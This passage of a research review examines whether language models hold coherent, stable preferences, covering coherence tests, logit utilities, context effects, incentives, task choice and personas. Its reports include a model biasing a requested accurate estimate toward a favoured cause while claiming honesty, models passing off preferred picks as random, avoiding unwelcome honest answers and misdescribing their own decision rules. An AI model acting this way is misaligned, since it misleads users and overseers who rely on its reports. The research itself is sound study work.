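Mazeika and colleagues interpret a repeated A as the model expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. But the example doesn't show that GPT-4o found $3,000 exactly as good as the car. If it did, it should have chosen $3,100 over the car. If it would still have picked A in both orders at $2,000 and at $5,000, it was more like the nurse who can't choose between her two jobs even after the pay for one goes up.

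A model may also choose the same letter regardless of option order because it has failed to work out the answer. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. On those questions, a small model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of where it appeared in the question. Averaging over both orders would make the model look indifferent between money that arrives before the deadline and money that doesn't.

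The most capable models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that could arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases. When such a model repeatedly answers A, it is more likely that the options are close.

### Outcomes in seven grades

A harder test is to compare outcomes that differ only slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For an outcome about a recession, the worst version might describe a deep slump and the best a mild one. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the versions in several ways, and the researchers dropped 46 of the original 146 sets.

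They then asked models to choose between each version and 30 fixed statements about other things. They asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose the graded outcome. With 100 outcomes and 30 statements, this gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions of one outcome over one statement. If a model has coherent preferences, it should choose an improved version at least as often as the version below it, so its curves should never fall.

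When a curve falls, the answers may be circular. Suppose a model prefers a moderate recession to some political event, and prefers that event to a mild recession. If it also prefers the mild recession to the moderate one, no utility function fits all three answers. When models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they identified the better one with an average accuracy of 97%. They were much less consistent when they compared each version with something else, and on average only 59.5% of their curves never fell.

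Six of the models took the test both with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers:

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a clear upward trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
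| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the first score in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5. Size mattered less. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, at least for fine distinctions. But developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of training.

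### A severe test with a loophole

A curve fails if it dips even once. If a model got each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, only about 60% of its curves would pass (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). On the same assumption, reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's success at each step from about 80% to 91%, a much smaller change than the one in the table.

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent agent to score close to 100%, but someone with perfectly ordered utilities could score well below that if her choices include some random error. Suppose she would choose one version over a fixed statement 50% of the time and the next, better version 55% of the time. If she answered 20 questions about each, she would choose the better version less often in nearly a third of such tests. The researchers reduced this noise by setting the models to give their highest-scoring answer each time. But with that setting,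 a trivial difference in wording can completely reverse the choice when two answers have almost the same score.

Milder measures show that models do respond to the grades, but unevenly. When the researchers fitted the closest curve that never reverses direction, it explained an average of 93% of the variation. Models' choices showed a statistically reliable upward trend in 77% of curves. The researchers also used most of a model's answers to predict the rest. They compared trials where the model chose the graded outcome with trials where it chose the fixed statement. In about 92% of these pairs, the predicted probability of choosing the graded outcome was higher for the trial where the model did choose it. This falls to 66% if the grades are shuffled.

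The strict test is too lenient in one respect, because flat curves pass it. A model that always answered A would choose the graded outcome in exactly half of the questions at every grade, and all its curves would count as coherent. No model was this bad, because such a model would have scored only 50% when comparing the versions directly. But Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best strict score, also had unusually flat curves and the smallest share with a clear upward trend. That share also fell in all six models when they used reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be sensible, since even the mildest recession may be worse than winning a prize, but it is little evidence of whether the model ranks recessions consistently.

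The lowest strict score, 10.1%, is also misleading. It belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and the researchers measured its preferences from the exact probabilities of its answers. These probabilities reveal even a tiny dip, whereas the other models' answers were usually all or nothing. This version scored above average on the first two milder measures, but its choices were harder to predict (79%, compared with an average of 92%).

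Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because the training data contains real disagreement on these subjects. But only one of the 100 outcomes was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so a few badly written versions of these outcomes could explain the difference.

The smooth results for numbers of lives saved don't contradict this. Numbers are easier to put in order than descriptions of a recession, and a fitted utility averages over many comparisons, which hides small reversals. Fitted utilities are probably reliable for predicting which of two very different outcomes a model will choose, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether it will choose consistently when one option improves slightly.

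### Reading the scores directly

A researcher with access to a model's internal calculations can see how strongly it favours each answer without counting choices. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this conversion has the same form as a standard random utility model, with the scores as utilities. If the score for A is 2 points higher than the score for B, the model chooses A over B 88% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a utility difference of 2.

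This is true of any model that generates text this way, so it can't show that the scores reflect preferences. A high score for A might come from the content of the option or from the letter itself. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behaved like utilities. They gave twelve models choices between investments, each described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They read the scores for the seven open models and mostly relied on repeated choices for the five proprietary ones. The models answered without reasoning first.

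| Test | Range of scores, where 1 is perfect |
|---|---|
| Answers with one of the offered letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Favours an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for every model |
| Passes through indifference as an investment gradually improves | 1.00 for every model |
| Gives no circular answers | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Treats two identical investments alike | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

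When both options were the same investment, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster argue that this does no economic harm, since the investor gets the same thing either way. It could do harm when two investments are similar but not identical. Suppose option A's score is 5 points ahead in one order and 1 point ahead after the investments are swapped. The letter A adds 3 points and the better investment adds 2, so the model picks A both times, even though A is the worse investment after the swap. The researchers remove the letter's effect by taking half the difference between the two leads, (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

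Averaging can't correct for the effect of a third option. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 means that adding C, which was worse than both A and B, changed the odds between A and B by a factor of about fifteen. That could turn an even choice into one where the model picks A over B 94% of the time. The models' rankings were much more stable than the strength of their preferences, which is a problem for any method that uses choice frequencies to measure how far apart two utilities are.

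Buchanan and Foster then fitted a simple utility function to the corrected answers:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more risk aversion. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' score differences. Every model was risk averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for the Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

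These differences could affect a client who lets a model invest for her. Suppose she can choose between an investment with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. If the model's β is 0.003, the values are 5.6 and 8.9, so it should choose the riskier investment. If its β is 0.011, they are 4.5 and 0.5, so it should choose the safer one. Unless the client gives clear instructions, her choice of model will partly determine how much risk she takes.

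### Installing a utility function

An analyst can train a language model to follow a known utility function and then check whether her method finds it, just as she could test a pricing procedure on a card that everyone knows is worth $2. She can't run this check on people because she can never compare her estimate with their true utility function.

Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments according to their formula, and then estimated β from investment choices that the copies hadn't seen in training:

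| | β used in training | β recovered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| More averse to risk | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but its reported standard errors imply that they fall just outside. The misses are too small to matter in practice, and they may come from the training rather than the estimate. Training also almost eliminated the bias towards one letter. The effect of a worse third option became smaller in the first copy and larger in the second.

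Mazeika and colleagues had tried something similar on a larger scale. They used a language model to simulate panels of American citizens, based on census profiles, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the panels' answers. On new questions, Llama's agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can change a model's answers to questions it hasn't seen, but it doesn't test the method of measurement, because nobody knew in advance whether the panels' preferences followed any utility function.

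The investment experiment shows that the method can find a utility function of the right form when a model has one. Untrained models might not have one, even if the formula fits their answers. The copies were also trained and tested on the same kind of question, so they may have learned only a rule for comparing two percentages. It would be more convincing to train a model on investments and then check whether it was equally cautious when choosing insurance, where the numbers look different but the attitude to risk should be the same.

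## Do language models' stated preferences hold in other contexts and guide what they do?

Buchanan and Foster's test used only one kind of question, but people ask language models to draft news articles, recommend charities and assess patients. A utility function fitted to A-or-B questions helps predict how models do these tasks only if the same preferences guide them there. Researchers have tested this by putting the same choices into other tasks, and by comparing models' answers with their later behavior.

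### The same choice inside a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, by Filip Trhlik and colleagues, put each choice in five contexts. In one, the model answered the bare question. In the other four, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to pick A or B to complete the text. The models could reason briefly before answering. The study collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

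In the first part, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, and found significantly different choices in 37% of these tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also had a significant effect in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5%, about the rate expected by chance, for changing the randomness of the model's output.

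The second part fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented in seven world regions and threats to an AI system. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. An exchange rate here is the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with the utility of "no change" set at 0. The largest of the five ratios was a median of 2.47 times the smallest.

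A model's ranking of outcomes can stay the same across contexts while the exchange rates between those outcomes change. Suppose a model's utilities for curing a disease, saving a life and receiving $1 million are 4, 2 and 1 when it answers the question on its own, and 4, 2.5 and 0.5 when it writes a Reddit post. The order is the same, but saving a life goes from being worth twice as much as the money to five times as much.

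Part of the factor of 2.47 is noise, because the largest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The ratios are also unstable when an outcome is barely better than no change, since a tiny shift in its utility can double them. Comparing lives with $1 million or $100 million should avoid most of that problem, but those ratios still varied by a factor of 1.89.

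Some of the shifts would matter to a safety evaluator. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing one death for six of the seven regions, compared with two in the video blog and none in the other contexts. An evaluator who asked only the bare question would have missed this.

The bare question isn't a neutral baseline either. In the country comparisons, all five models favoured richer countries more than their average across contexts when asked the bare question, and less than that average in the video blog. In the utility rankings, only the Reddit post's ranking differed more from those in the other contexts than the bare question's did.

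These results could mean that the models' values changed or only that their idea of a suitable answer did, and Trhlik and colleagues leave the question open. The nurse would stress different things in a recruitment leaflet for the hospice and a letter to her bank, even if her utilities stayed the same. A model that writes a script for someone else to read aloud may likewise choose what that speaker would say. In either case, the rates measured with bare questions would be a poor guide for a company that uses the model to write scripts.

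### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) varied which answers models were allowed to give. They ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. The first ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and the second came from 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values. The researchers call the choices in the dilemmas "revealed" preferences, although the dilemmas were imaginary and the answers had no consequences.

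They ran three versions, in which a model sometimes had to choose and sometimes could also answer "equal preference" or "depends":

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much higher (for Llama 3.1 405B, up from about 0.2 to 0.7) |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

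The rise and the collapse both happened because the researchers discarded neutral answers before they built the rankings. Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between privacy and justice. If it must choose between privacy and justice, it will pick one arbitrarily, perhaps because of the order in which they appear, and that pick will count as much as the firm one. If it can answer "depends", that answer is discarded, and the ranking reflects the model's firmer priorities, which are more likely to show up again in the dilemmas.

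In the dilemmas, the same filter removed almost all of some models' answers. If a model answers "depends" to 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain. If each of these sets one value against another, each of the sixteen values appears only seven or eight times on average, so a few odd choices can move a value several places in the ranking. Too few choices remained for the low correlations to show whether models act against their stated values.

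The improved match in the second version covers at most about half of each model's comparisons, because models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. Researchers could keep the neutral answers and treat them as a sign that two values are close, as Flanigan and Si's program did with undecided respondents. But a model may have learned to say "it depends" about any moral question. To check, researchers could require the model to choose on the same questions, then ask again with the options swapped. If the model picked the same value both times, it had a preference despite its neutral answer.

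Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' choices match their stated rankings by telling each model its own ranking before presenting the dilemmas. A few models became slightly more consistent with their rankings, but many others, including the Claude models, became less consistent.

### Offering a preferred outcome for good work

If a model's stated preferences guide what it does, it might work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tested this with seven models. The researchers first fitted each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a policy. They then asked it to write a competition entry and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The entry was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation.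 Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it ranked highly and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first, leaving out ties |
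|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. Even 53.6% would correspond to a quality difference of 0.14 on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 1.20 for the instruction to try hard.

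The effect didn't grow when the two outcomes' utilities were further apart or when the models could reason before writing their essays. The models had room to improve, because their essays for preferred outcomes were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, which the effort instruction had easily beaten. They also wrote worse essays for harmful causes, so some promised consequences did affect them. But that could be a trained reluctance to assist with harm, so it doesn't show that they believed the sponsor's promise.

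A conscientious translator might behave similarly. She would name her favourite charity if asked, but she wouldn't do worse work because her fee was going to her second favourite. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both options saved lives, so a model could likewise have real preferences between them and still write equally well. However, we might expect the translator to try harder for a good cause than for nothing, and the models didn't do that even when 1,000 human lives were at stake. The fitted utilities don't seem to act as incentives for this kind of work, but they might still guide what a model chooses to do.

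Zhou and Ackerman cite a study that fits this distinction. Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is a choice between outcomes, so it resembles the original questions more than writing a better essay does.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

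Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made twenty models carry out their choices. A model named one of two tasks on the first line of its response and then had to start work on it. The options came from three sets:

- A shorter or longer batch of the same work, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors.
- Two questions to answer, mostly from the website Quora.
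- Two professional tasks from different industries.

For the same amount of text, models chose the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly every model's favourite questions were "leisure" questions, which the researchers wrote by letting models produce anything they liked and then working backwards to questions that would prompt similar text. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On average, having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score enough for a model to choose an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time.

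The models ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between models, but agreed less about professional tasks. More capable models gave fewer circular answers. That trend weakened when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option they were shown, and for professional tasks it almost disappeared.

Wang and colleagues call their design incentive-compatible because the model has to do the task it picks. This gives the model a reason to answer truthfully only if it cares which task it does, and researchers can't assume it does. But even if it doesn't, the experiment still measures behavior, because the model chooses a task and starts it. If a company lets a model decide which job to do first, a model with the same tendency could leave the tedious jobs for last.

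It is less clear what the models were responding to. The leisure questions were the only ones in the main set of 200 that a language model had written, and models preferred well-written questions, so style could explain part of the leisure questions' appeal. Language models also labelled the questions' features, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The study didn't compare these choices with utilities for events like those in Mazeika and colleagues' list, so it doesn't show whether a model's stated ranking of outcomes would predict the jobs it picks.

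### Answers that favour an outcome

Preferences can also affect the content of an answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that he had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The user asked for the most accurate figure, but most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, the donation would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first worked out 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and answered 36 million. The summary of its reasoning contained repeated claims that it was giving an honest estimate.

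Here the researchers inferred the model's values from the bias that those values were supposed to explain. Another of their tests avoids this circularity. Models first said how much they liked various human leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked them to choose at random between two activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred, and usually presented the choice as random. Their stated preferences therefore predicted their choices in a different task, even though they had been asked to ignore preferences.

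In an exploratory experiment in the same paper, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the essay competition result. One possible explanation is that completing the transfer helps the recipient directly, whereas a better essay helps only if judges choose it and a sponsor keeps a promise. That explanation would need its own test. Betley and colleagues also note that many of the biases they found were small.

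### Describing their own priorities

A user might ask a model how it weighs the considerations in a decision instead of running these experiments. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with models' decisions about patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or a childhood illness. The models estimated the chance that each patient was ill and, separately, decided whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers used both sets of answers to infer how bad each model seemed to consider a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, relative to one another.

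All the models rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. A model that rates a missed illness as 19 times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1/20, or 5%. If it does so only above 20%, its decisions imply that a missed illness is four times as bad (0.8/0.2).

The costs each model reported for the task as a whole predicted 24% to 58% of its decisions, depending on the model, while the costs fitted to its choices predicted 61% to 82%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred so often that a deferral cost near zero predicted most of their decisions. But a model that reports a larger cost and then nearly always defers has still misdescribed how it decides.

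When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the costs implied by their decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. In a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. Just adding a probability to the prompt, even one the models had estimated themselves, made them less inclined to defer. This is another context effect, since the patients hadn't changed.

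Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, got somewhat better results with a simpler question. Models chose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and effectiveness, and named the attribute that mattered most. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. Models named the attribute with the largest fitted influence 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes, because two attributes can matter almost equally. The models also hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their explanations carried some information about their choices.

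In more complicated settings too, a language model's earlier choices may predict its behaviour better than its elicited preferences do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Axel Abels and colleagues had language models play three games in which a player's own gain could conflict with the interests of the group or the environment. Preferences measured with fifteen standard tests didn't consistently predict how the language models played, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. The games were similar enough to be scored on the same four considerations, so we don't know how far this would extend to other kinds of decision.

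### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues' simulations of politicians showed that a model's utilities can change with the character it plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such characters, or personas, share anything inside the model with its default helpful assistant.

Researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from each model's internal activity. For tasks left out of the probe's training, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

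The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should therefore have predicted the evil character's utilities badly. Instead, the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak but positive, which suggests that Gemma uses partly the same internal signal for "good by this character's standards" whichever character it plays.

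The signal also affected Gemma's choices. When the researchers strengthened it for one task and weakened it for the other, the assistant had about a 99% chance of choosing the first task, compared with about 1% when they reversed the changes. The same intervention worked almost as well on the other characters. In open-ended conversation, it made the evil character more evil but didn't make the assistant evil.

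The researchers looked for a fixed set of preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear evidence of one. The intervention also had no comparable effect in Qwen, and after further training had turned Qwen into a sadist, a probe trained on the assistant could barely predict the sadist's preferences. A model may reuse the assistant's mechanisms when it is prompted to play a character but not when it is retrained to be one.

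Developers have started to report preference tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report which tasks the models choose, and relate the choices to five features, including how helpful, harmful or difficult a task is. Trhlik and colleagues report that the Mythos Preview card found substantial shifts in the model's choices depending on who asked and how. That test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. Still, the shifts are a practical problem for a developer who wants to act on a model's preferences about its own treatment, because two interviewers could get different answers.

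### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers could interpret these findings in at least three ways, and each makes different predictions:

| Reading | When the task changes | When the character changes | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has one stable set of values | Rankings and exchange rates stay the same, apart from noise | The same values remain detectable underneath | It favours preferred outcomes wherever it can affect them |
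| The model has a family of stances, each tied to a context | Preferences change, but are repeatable within each context | They change, because a character is another kind of context | Its preferences predict conduct only in similar contexts |
| The preferences belong to an adopted character | Preferences stay the same as long as the character does | They change and may reverse | It does what that character would do |

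The first reading can explain why broad rankings hold across contexts, but so can the others, since almost any character would rank saving a life above receiving money. The first reading has more trouble explaining the exchange rates. If the model's values were stable, a life's worth in money shouldn't nearly double because the model is writing a different kind of text. A defender could reply that the values stayed the same and only the model's guess about what the user wanted changed. Researchers would then need a way to measure the values that doesn't depend on such guesses.

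Trhlik and colleagues favour the second reading and describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". This description fits their results well, but it could fit almost any result if researchers can count each new shift as another stance. It becomes testable when it predicts the direction of a shift. The finding that all five models shifted in the same direction in the video blog gives it some support, and it would gain more if new models did the same.

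The third reading explains why an evil character reverses many of the assistant's choices. It can also explain the essay competition, because a diligent assistant would work equally hard for any good cause. The aversion to tedious work is harder to explain, since developers train assistants to do whatever users need, including dull jobs. Wang and colleagues take this aversion as a sign that models have preferences nobody intended. Training may instead have produced a character slightly different from the one developers intended, but this explanation weakens the reading unless we can describe the character before seeing its choices.

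The last two readings are hard to separate because a new task, such as writing a video blog, often has the model speak as a new character too. A better experiment would vary the task and the character separately. Researchers could first ask the assistant, always speaking as itself, to advise a journalist, a teacher and a video blogger on where to donate. They could then keep the request fixed and have the model answer as each of those people. If its exchange rates held steady in the first part but changed in the second, the preferences would seem to belong to the character. If they changed in both, the second reading would look better. If they held steady in both, the case for one stable set of values would be much stronger than it is now.
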